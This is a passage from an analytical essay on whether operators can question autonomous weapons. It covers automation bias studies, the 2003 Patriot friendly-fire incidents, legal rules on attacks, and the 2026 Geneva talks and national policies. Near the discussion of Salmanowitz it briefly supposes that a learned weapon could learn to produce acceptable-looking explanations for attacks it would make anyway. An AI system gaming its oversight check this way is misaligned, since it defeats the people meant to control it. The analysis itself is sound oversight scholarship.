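With weapons, the worst mistakes may occur in cases that look easy. Maoz's munitions store had a clear military purpose and the strike had a 92% chance of success, so an operator who asks questions only about difficult cases would probably have approved it. Real operators might ask more often than the experiment's participants did, because lives are at stake, while participants lost only part of a small cash bonus for a mistake. The participants may also have had little to gain from asking, because the detailed display did not improve accuracy in this experiment when everyone had to see it, although it did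 when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their studies so far.

People also check information less carefully once they have a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task, with recommendations in half of the missions. The recommendations made participants faster and more accurate overall, but worse at noticing when the system had miscalculated something on the screen. An operator who reads that the drone recommends the truck may likewise overlook an error in the data about the truck. However, the extra information significantly improved participants' choices only when it came with a recommendation, so leaving recommendations out isn't an obvious solution.

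Confidence figures have been less useful than reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people made better decisions when they were told how the system reached its advice, but not when they were told how confident it was. When confidence was low, participants rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so their decisions were no better overall.

### Accepting wrong advice

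*Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automated systems and moderately improved their speed, but also made them depend more on the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise note that in several experiments, people with more information became more inclined to agree with the advice. They rejected bad advice no more often, and sometimes less often.

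An operator's accuracy can therefore rise even when wrongful attacks increase. Suppose a system recommends 100 attacks, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, an operator approves 80 of the right ones and rejects 5 of the wrong ones, which makes 85 correct decisions and 5 wrongful attacks. With explanations, the operator approves 88 of the right ones and rejects 3 of the wrong ones, which makes 91 correct decisions but 7 wrongful attacks. So an army that tests a weapon's explanations should report wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately.

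The American military's research agency, DARPA, ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. David Gunning and colleagues report in their 2021 retrospective that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and explanations that took too much effort to interpret could make performance worse. Some teams found that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

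That last finding seems to conflict with the evidence that information makes people more inclined to agree. The difference may be whether an explanation exposes the mistake. In Tatasciore and colleagues' detailed display, an obstacle the program had overlooked was visibly missing from its calculation, so anyone who compared the display with the map could find the error. A heat map doesn't let the operator make that kind of comparison.

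Automation bias also depends on the person. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them more prone to automation bias. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people with different backgrounds without testing the effect of training.

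Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She also gives an example of human intervention making things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably. Operators can also be wrong to override a weapon, for instance if they stop a ship's defences from firing at a real missile. Good answers should help them recognise when to override a weapon and when not to.

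### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them, either automatically or on an operator's command. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

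The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They sent the object a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

According to the inquiry, the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered many types of missile from around the world, when they should have been based on the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them well for false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

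On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, an approach that would make sense under a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in a region with up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four allied countries. The units could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

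Asking the system some obvious questions would not have saved the Tornado. If the operators had asked what the object was, the system would have told them it was an anti-radiation missile. If they had asked why, it could have answered that the object's flight met the criteria for such a missile and that it had not replied to the identification signal. Both answers would have been faithful to the system's reasoning, and they would have made the operators more confident in the wrong classification.

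It would have been more useful for the crew to ask what else the object could be. A true answer would have included a friendly aircraft descending towards its base with a broken transponder. The crew could also have asked what would change the classification. If the answer was a change in the object's flight path, they would have had a reason to watch it for a few more seconds. Patriot would have needed software that tracked alternative explanations, and the crew would have had to accept the risk that a real missile could kill them while they waited. Nobody can know whether they would have held their fire. A working link to headquarters, where someone might have known that a Tornado was on its way home, could have helped them at least as much as better answers from Patriot.

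A person decided to fire at the Tornado, but weapons that fire without approval can make the same kind of mistake. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend warships at close range. Once someone activates them, they attack any target that falls within preset limits on features such as speed and angle of approach, even if it is friendly. Human supervisors can stop such an attack by disabling the guns, but only if they recognise the mistake in time.

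Poor presentation can also mislead a crew even when the system has the right data. Puscas agrees with Wood that overconfidence contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster, but she also blames an overly complex display that made the crew think the airliner was descending towards them when it was not. If she is right, the crew needed a clear statement of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which is simpler to provide than an explanation of the software's reasoning.

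### How many questions fit into a minute

A rough calculation shows how little time a crew may have. Suppose an object is 20 km away and approaching at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in

20,000 / 300 ≈ 67 seconds.

If tracking and interception take 35 of those seconds, about 32 remain. An operator can ask two questions in that time if it takes 15 seconds to ask each one, read the answer and think about it. If ten such objects arrive together, the operator has about 3 seconds for each.

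| Situation | Time until arrival | Time left for questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object at 20 km, 300 m/s | 67 s | 32 s | 2 |
| Ten objects at 20 km, 300 m/s | 67 s | 32 s, or 3 s each | 2 in total |
| One object at 20 km, 600 m/s | 33 s | None | 0 |
| One object at 40 km, 300 m/s | 133 s | 98 s | 6 |

If the radar detects the object at twice the distance, the crew has time for six questions instead of two, because tracking and interception still take 35 seconds. Halving the time per question would allow only four. A force that wants its crews to ask more questions may therefore benefit more from a better radar, or a second radar further forward, than from a faster interface.

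The calculation also assumes that the operator is ready. Puscas explains that people can't stay attentive to a screen when nothing happens for long periods. An expert she interviewed describes command centres where all is quiet until something suddenly happens and the staff struggle to make sense of it. If an operator needs 20 of the 32 seconds to work out what is going on, the remaining 12 aren't enough for a single question. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, better information didn't make up for the harm that high time pressure or competing tasks did to people's decisions.

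Designers have to decide what a weapon does if time runs out before the operator has finished questioning it. A weapon that a person only supervises attacks unless the operator stops it, while one that needs approval holds fire until it gets it. Attacking by default may be reasonable for a warship facing missiles on the open sea. It's much harder to defend for a drone hunting radars near a hospital, because the drone can often circle while the operator asks questions. Circling uses fuel and may expose the drone to enemy fire, but it lets designers and commanders partly decide how long the operator has.

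### Swarms and lost links

Time is also short when one person supervises many weapons. The 2017 thesis *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* cites an estimate that one operator can manage four or five unmanned vehicles if the vehicles have a good deal of automation, such as autopilots. Asking each drone one 15-second question takes 75 seconds for five drones and 25 minutes for a hundred, by which time the first answers may be too old to be useful.

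An operator could instead question the whole swarm at once, for example by asking which drones plan to attack within 300 metres of a protected site. The reply might name two drones out of a hundred, and the operator could then question only those. An average would be much less useful, because the swarm could report an average confidence of 95% in its targets even if two drones' identifications were little better than guesses.

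"Why" questions about a swarm's behaviour may have no good answer. Suppose each drone follows simple rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours and flying towards the strongest signal. If the swarm splits in two and half of it heads for a village, each drone can accurately report which rule it followed, but no drone contains a plan to split the swarm. Engineers would have to rerun the whole swarm in simulation to find out what caused the split. Before launch, an operator could use the same simulation to see where the swarm might go.

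PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* quotes a researcher who found no evidence that pilots' bad experiences with one technology spoiled their view of similar ones, though he warns that this is one study and needs replication. The pilots' attitude is sensible if the machines are independent. But if a hundred drones run the same software and one mistakes a van for a radar, the others would probably make the same mistake, so the operator should become more suspicious of all of them.

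If a drone has no antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, nobody can question it in flight. If the link is poor, the operator may receive an answer that was true when the drone sent it but is now out of date. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, so "no people near the target" may describe a target it has already left behind. The interface should label the answer as the drone's last known state and show what the drone may have done since. The RoboLeader experiment suggests that a timestamp alone could confuse people.

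### Warnings, friction and prepared answers

An operator who has time for only two questions needs help choosing what to ask about. The system can provide some of that help by giving warnings unprompted. Suppose it classifies 200 objects in a day and gets two of them wrong. A second program checks each classification and raises a warning for 90% of the wrong ones, but also for 5% of the right ones. On average it produces

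2 × 0.90 + 198 × 0.05 = 11.7

warnings a day. At 15 seconds each, the operator can look into all of them in about three minutes. Asking one question about every object would take 50 minutes.

But only 1.8 of the 11.7 warnings, or about 15%, concern a real mistake. After a week of mostly false alarms, an operator may start dismissing them. The warning therefore has to give a reason that the operator can check quickly, such as "matches a missile, but also matches a friendly aircraft on the return route". Simply telling people to be careful may achieve little. In the experiment reported in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever participants' trust in the system was inappropriate, it told them to take their time and check the display, but their decisions became no more accurate.

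Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose tools that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. One, the "reflection machine", prompts people to examine their own decision, for instance by asking the operator what evidence they have that a truck is military. Another presents "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the advice. Both suit a planned strike, where an extra minute does little harm. In missile defence, a question from the machine would take half of the operator's 32 seconds.

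Designers can also try to keep operators alert before anything happens. Puscas reports that the British defence ministry has suggested interfaces that have operators search for particular objects or explore anomalies. An expert she interviewed thinks the only real answer is to give people meaningful tasks, which would rule out button presses that only prove someone is awake. A drone operator could, for example, check the protected sites on the map against the live image and correct any that have changed, which would improve the drone's data as well as the operator's attention.

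Puscas also warns that a simple display may hide complexity that the operator needs to know about. A dashboard that reveals more of the AI's workings, however, can burden the operator. A single line could give the planned target, the strongest reason for doubt and the time left to stop the attack, with further detail for operators who have time to open it. This display would need testing because it differs from those in the experiments, and an operator might still read the target and skip the reason for doubt.

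Preparing answers in advance saves the most time. Before a shift, engineers or the crew could run the weapon's software on the dozen situations most likely to cause trouble and write a short list of the results. For the Patriot crew in Kuwait, one entry might have read: "A friendly aircraft that descends towards you without a transponder signal can appear as an anti-radiation missile. Its classification may change if it turns." A crew that had read this beforehand would not have needed to use any of their minute to ask.

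## What law and policy demand

A careful force could choose to prepare a list like the one for the Patriot crew. Laws and military policies could also oblige it to help operators by requiring three things. The first is that the weapon be understandable, meaning that someone with the right documents and training could work out how it behaves. The second is that its operators actually understand it. The third is that they be able to question it.

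The law of armed conflict, the drafts from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and American, British and NATO policy all require, in some form, that a weapon be understandable or that its operators understand it. None of them requires that operators be able to find out what the weapon would do in a particular situation. A drone with a clear manual meets the first requirement even if nobody reads the manual, and a crew that has studied the manual meets the second. But that crew may still have no way to find out what the drone would do if a bus stopped beside today's target.

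### What an attacker has to know

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict already applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out that law's rules on attacks most fully. The United States and Turkey never joined the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law. Three rules determine most of what an attacker needs to know.

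The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Whoever launches the radar-hunting drone therefore has to know what it will strike, including whether it will strike vans with dishes on their roofs. The rule doesn't in itself require them to know how the drone tells a van from a radar.

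Proportionality compares two forecasts, the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. Suppose a drone sometimes confuses buses with radar trucks and has, on average, a 1% chance of hitting a bus near its target and killing all 30 people aboard. The expected harm is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 deaths. If the chance rises to 20% at noon, when the bus stops beside the target, the expected harm is then 6 deaths. To make the comparison, a commander needs to know that the risk is much higher at noon, but doesn't need to know why the drone confuses the two vehicles.

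The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Nobody can call off an attack by a drone that has no communications link, so whoever launches it has good reason to ask beforehand when it would break off an attack by itself. Under the law, the answer could come from a manual, an engineer or a test just as well as from the drone.

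"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so using an optional feature could become a duty. Suppose a crew has a copy of the drone's software on a laptop, needs ten minutes to test it on a simulation of the site, and has an hour to spare. If the crew skips the test and the drone hits a bus, it would be hard to argue that no further check was feasible. A crew without the laptop would have a better defence. The law may therefore require attackers to use a question function they have without requiring anyone to build one, which would give armies an incentive not to buy one.

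### Whether an unexplained output is good enough

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises ten questions about unexplainable AI in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). The first is whether a process can count as discriminating between targets if nobody can explain its outcome. When he applies this question to proportionality, he asks instead about a process whose outcome nobody can *predict*.

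The change matters because an output can be predictable without being explainable. The three rules depend on prediction, so a weapon that behaved consistently in thousands of realistic trials could comply with them even if no engineer could say how its classifier works. A weapon whose effects nobody can predict could not comply, even if its software produced a good explanation of each strike afterwards.

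Boothby's second question is whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system turns inputs into outputs. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could fail disastrously later. The drone that learned to attack trucks because every radar in training stood on one would have this fault. An explanation is legally useful as evidence that the weapon will behave as well in the field as it did in its tests. The test results may be enough if the field closely resembles the test range. Otherwise, the attacker needs an explanation, new tests or tighter limits on where the weapon can go.

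Linked systems are harder to explain. One program might find vehicles, another rank them and a third choose when to attack. Boothby asks whether anyone could explain the final output, even if they could explain each program's output separately. An officer might learn that the third program attacked a truck because it was at the top of the list, and that the second had put it there because the first had identified it with 97% confidence. The officer would still not know whether the three programs together favour vehicles on crowded roads.

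Boothby thinks states will probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set thresholds for different uses. On a scale from zero to ten, a system that helps decide whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and any system involved in the use of force might need a high score. These thresholds will work only if somebody finds a way to measure trustworthiness. A single score, like an average error rate, would also hide differences between settings, because a drone that deserves a nine over open desert may deserve a three beside a building site.

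He also says that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues comply with the law, within the limits in the accompanying documents. This shifts much of the duty to understand a weapon from its user to the state that reviewed it. But the assumption covers the weapon in general, and a commander still has to take precautions in each attack. The commander can't learn from last year's document that a school opened beside the target last week, or how the drone would respond to it.

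Some of Boothby's questions compare AI with people. He accepts that humans make mistakes too, but suggests that others can identify, understand and learn from those mistakes, which may be impossible with AI. This somewhat overstates the difference, because people's explanations can also be false and engineers can rerun software if they have a record of its inputs. His point is stronger for a drone that exploded without sending back any data.

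Finally, he considers whether the law permits autonomous weapons only if someone can explain how the weapons reach their outputs. He replies that some elements of such weapons already exist, that fully autonomous ones are foreseeable, and that a state fighting for survival is likely to pursue technology that promises a significant advantage. That is a realistic prediction of what states will do, but it doesn't settle what the law permits.

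Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was more hopeful about explanations. She wrote that they would help people find the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants in simulations, though they would not improve that ability. Lawyers could then argue about whether the weapon is accurate enough instead of whether anyone can predict it. If it later failed, they could trace responsibility to whoever had seen the explanations and decided to delegate the task to the weapon.

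Salmanowitz also suggested that engineers could program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This might work for a planner that generates its explanation from the same data as its decision. It would be risky for a learned system, because if engineers rewarded the system for attacks that passed the check, it could learn to produce acceptable explanations for attacks it was going to make anyway. Salmanowitz wrote that her whole discussion depended on the success of DARPA's research programme and similar projects, and the programme's results in 2021 were mixed.

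### The Red Cross position

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is stricter than a rule about prediction alone, but it concerns a weapon's effects, not its internal workings. A user who can say "it will attack any vehicle in this valley that transmits on these frequencies" has explained the effects without knowing anything about the code. The proposal therefore requires users to understand the effects, but not to gain that understanding by questioning the weapon.

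The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applies this position to a draft from the Geneva talks. The draft prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, and set requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC sees these provisions together as a practical version of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

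The ICRC also wants two limits that would leave operators with fewer questions to ask. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A drone allowed to attack such buses would have to detect how each one is being used at the time of the attack. A drone allowed to attack only tanks would avoid that problem, though it could still misidentify a bulldozer as a tank or kill people nearby.

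### How explainability entered and left the Geneva text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block any wording.

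The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* stated that countries should use testing, guidance and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. It also called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and measures against automation bias, but didn't mention explainability. These measures are versions of the first and second requirements, and all of them used the word "should". Another measure would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning in real time, unless a person intervened. That would have helped anyone who relied on an answer the weapon gave before launch.

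The draft that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists under 7 July 2026 again included explainability, along with predictability, reliability and traceability. States argued about the four terms for most of the day on 2 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the morning session. It has some errors and no official status, but the states' positions are clear enough.

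| Position on the four terms | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep all four | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots |
| Add "adequately" or "sufficiently" | France, Australia, Singapore, Turkey, Britain |
| Accept predictability and reliability, but question the other two | India, United Arab Emirates |
| Define the terms before agreeing to them | Russia |
| Replace the clause with tests of reliability | United States |

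Pakistan's delegate gave the most careful defence, arguing that people can judge an attack beforehand only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that their judgment is reliable only if the weapon then behaves that way consistently. Traceability and explainability matter after the attack, because investigators can't hold anyone to account if they can't reconstruct what happened. On this view, explainability would mainly serve investigators, while an operator who needs to know before launch what the drone would do near a bus gets more from predictability.

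The United States objected to any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", saying that no such norm exists in the law of armed conflict. This seems right as a statement of the law, which regulates attacks. Someone could know every line of a weapon's code and still use the weapon unlawfully. But an attacker who has no idea what a weapon will do can't comply with the rules on attacks. The American delegation partly accepted this. Its own proposal kept the aim that people can understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, as long as the text tied that aim to the rules on attacks.

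India and Russia complained that the terms had no agreed meaning. India added that it didn't know what "explainable" and "traceable" would require of a weapon's designers. This criticism is fair, because the clause didn't specify who must be able to explain what to whom. France thought that complete explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in weapons that use machine learning. Turkey wanted the word "adequately" because nobody can guarantee that a complex system will be perfectly predictable. The word makes the clause realistic but lets each state decide what counts as adequate.

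Turkey also argued that it isn't settled who is criminally responsible when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention, and wanted softer wording on individual accountability. The chair replied that the draft included terms such as traceability because of this difficulty.

Britain came closest to specifying who should be able to get an explanation. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. Those people would include a commander and perhaps an operator, but an engineer's briefing could have met the requirement, so it would not have given them a way to question the weapon. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state, supported predictability and reliability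 as "ordinary common sense" but did not mention explainability in its comments on the clause.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the four terms and somewhat clarified what they required. But he had changed the sentence about understanding, so that states would only have to ensure that people *can* understand a weapon's capabilities. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. In effect, he had replaced the second requirement with the first. An army could meet the new wording even if its crews didn't understand their drone, as long as they were able to.

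The group adopted its final report the following night. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organisation says states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, but doesn't say which of them insisted on this deletion. By its account, the report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. That wording implies that somebody understands the weapon, but doesn't specify who or how well. A United Nations transcript of the last evening shows that Turkey stated for the record, before the adoption, that it didn't regard the wording as setting any new legal standard.

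### The review conference of November 2026

The report then went to the convention's review conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November until before dawn on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

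The states compromised on two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It urged states to answer the call of the 163 countries that had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

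These counts of supporters measure different things, because voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a state to less than demanding negotiations in Geneva does. Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that had demanded negotiations by September. Seventy of them were members of the convention, or 55% of its 128 members. Under the consensus rule, that majority can't outvote the other members.

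Supporters of explainability have two more years to restore it, but they have to start from a report that omits it and persuade the same states that questioned it in September. Ireland's delegate said then that the important thing was to keep the concepts in the text so that later negotiators could take them up. A treaty could still require explainability without using the term, for instance by requiring states to ensure that operators can find out before launch what a weapon would attack. That might be easier to agree on, since it would address India's complaint that nobody knows what the term means in practice.

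### The American directive and its revision

In Geneva, the United States resisted a general duty to understand weapons, but its own policy includes something close to one. The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023 and kept the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. It isn't clear how much human influence is "appropriate", as Salmanowitz observed of the same phrase in the earlier policy.

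The directive sets more specific requirements for interfaces, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Training must ensure that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions, including what it can do and where it fails. For weapons that use AI, the relevant personnel must also have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be auditable.

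This covers the first two requirements fairly well, but not the third. Operators can learn from status feedback what the weapon is doing, but not why, what its constraints would prevent, or what it would do if a bus appeared. A radar-hunting drone's interface could comply with just a stop button and three lights marked "searching", "approaching" and "attacking", as long as the crew had trained on it. That training might cover how the drone responds to a bus, but only if the instructors had thought to include it.

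The 2023 wording of the policy may no longer be in force. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of a Bloomberg story on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

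A revision could affect operators even if it left the interface rules unchanged, because the directive's duties depend on which systems count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) contends that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. For instance, if a new definition excluded drones that choose among targets within a class a person has selected, the interface rules might no longer cover the kind of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

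The Pentagon has already changed a related document, its targeting doctrine. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the revision, approved in April without public disclosure, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any.

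A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The statement describes present practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future, so they don't strictly conflict. But if people move from starting attacks to monitoring them, they will have less time to find out what a system is doing, and a rule that gives them only the system's status will be less adequate than it is now.

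### British and NATO principles

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for dependable AI in JSP 936, a 2024 directive that puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. Under one of these, "understanding", the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers must deliberately build in mechanisms that make this possible. This principle covers both the first and second requirements and resembles the wording that the British delegate proposed in Geneva.

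NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of reviews and checking procedures. The principle doesn't specify who must understand them, so a weapon that only the engineers at a national test centre could understand might well comply.

### How near the texts come to a right to ask

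The table compares the wording of the texts. The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva drafts are not law, and the American, British and NATO documents are policies that their makers can change.

| Text | Must the weapon be understandable? | Must its users understand it? | Must they be able to question it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Not in itself | Enough to foresee and limit an attack's effects | No |
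| Red Cross proposal | Its effects must be | Yes, as far as its effects are concerned | No |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Its interface should be | They should know its capabilities and limits | No |
| Geneva drafts, July to September 2026 | Yes | Indirectly, through guidance and training | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Its interface must be | Yes, through training | No |
| British principles and JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, if they are "relevant" people | No |
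| NATO principles | Yes | Not specified | No |

The British wording comes nearest to the third requirement. A program that lets a crew try out situations on a laptop would be one mechanism for understanding a weapon, but so would a manual or a training course, and the principle doesn't specify which to use. Officials could take the American rule on interfaces in the same direction by deciding that an interface is "readily understandable" only if operators can ask it why it marked an object as a target, but neither text obliges them to require this.

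A government that wanted to require that operators can question a weapon would have to specify which questions the weapon or a copy of its software must be able to answer, who may ask them and before which decision, and how often the answers must be correct in tests. If the rule said only that "operators must be able to question the weapon", a supplier could comply by attaching a language model to the ground station, whether or not its answers were true. IEEE 7001 could provide part of the wording, since one of its levels calls for a function that answers what-if questions, but a buyer would have to add the standard of accuracy.

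## Questions asked before launch and after the attack

Even if the law required weapons to answer questions, an operator who has half a minute to decide, or whose drone has no antenna, could not ask any during the attack. In delegated questioning, other people ask those questions before or after the attack and pass on what they learn. Reviewers and test engineers can question a weapon months before anyone uses it, a commander can question it in simulation the day before a mission, and investigators can question its software afterwards.

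If reviewers and engineers question a weapon on the operator's behalf, the operator can still foresee how it will behave. An operator who has read that a drone confuses buses with radar trucks can keep it away from a bus route without having questioned it. Reviewers and engineers also have more time and better access to the software than a crew does. But the operator can't ask them a follow-up question during the attack, and they can't ask about things that only the operator knows, such as a market that moved to a new street that morning. Questions asked after an attack can't improve control over it, but they can improve control over the next one and help establish who is responsible.

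The answers also have to reach the operator. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal analysis of AI whose workings people can't follow, says Patriot's developers paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses during design. The crews of 2003 therefore didn't know about weaknesses they could have allowed for. The paper concludes that engineers should make a weapon's behaviour understandable during development, because nobody can expect a commander to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. That is right about tracing a network's weights, but a crew can run the software on a simulated site for ten minutes without looking at the weights.

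### The weapon review

The first chance to ask questions is often the weapon review. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state must keep the weapon off the battlefield if the law would prohibit every use, and set conditions if it would prohibit only some. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that over 170 states have joined the protocol, but cites a 2019 article that identified fewer than 20 countries conducting such reviews. The United States and Israel, which haven't joined, review their weapons anyway.

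US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe the American legal review in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The review's three main questions are whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the lawyers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

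None of the three questions is about the weapon's goals, but to tell whether a learned system is indiscriminate, a reviewer has to find out what it has learned to attack. Buchan says reviewers don't have to be technology experts but must understand the weapon well enough to follow its training process and test results. For the radar-hunting drone, that would mean asking at least the following questions.

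| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did training reward, and what did the training scenes have in common? | The scoring formula, and tests that separate radars from the trucks they usually stand on |
| What else does the drone attack? | Tests with lookalikes, such as vans with dishes on their roofs |
| Where does it begin to fail? | Tests that add fog, crowds or camouflage until it makes mistakes |
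| What does it do without a link, a position or an up-to-date map? | Simulated failures of each |
| Can its behaviour change after approval? | The software version, and proof that learning is switched off |

The answers depend on where a force intends to use the weapon. *Algorithmic fog of war* gives the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket launcher that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. A reviewer who approves a drone for open desert therefore has not assessed it for use in a town, and should write that limit into the approval. The crew can then follow a simple rule, such as "do not use within 2 km of housing", without knowing which test led to it.

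A review can also lead officials to reject a weapon. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an American weapon called LOCAAS. It could fly about 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers, and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let the weapon request input from an operator, but it would have added cost, and the enemy could have attacked the link. The American CAPTOR mine raised fewer doubts because it lay in deep water and listened only for submarines, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

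### When an update needs a new review

A review covers only the version of the software that the reviewers examined. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which enemy crews put tyres on their tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Engineers could retrain the software within hours, but the retrained weapon might also attack lorries carrying tyres.

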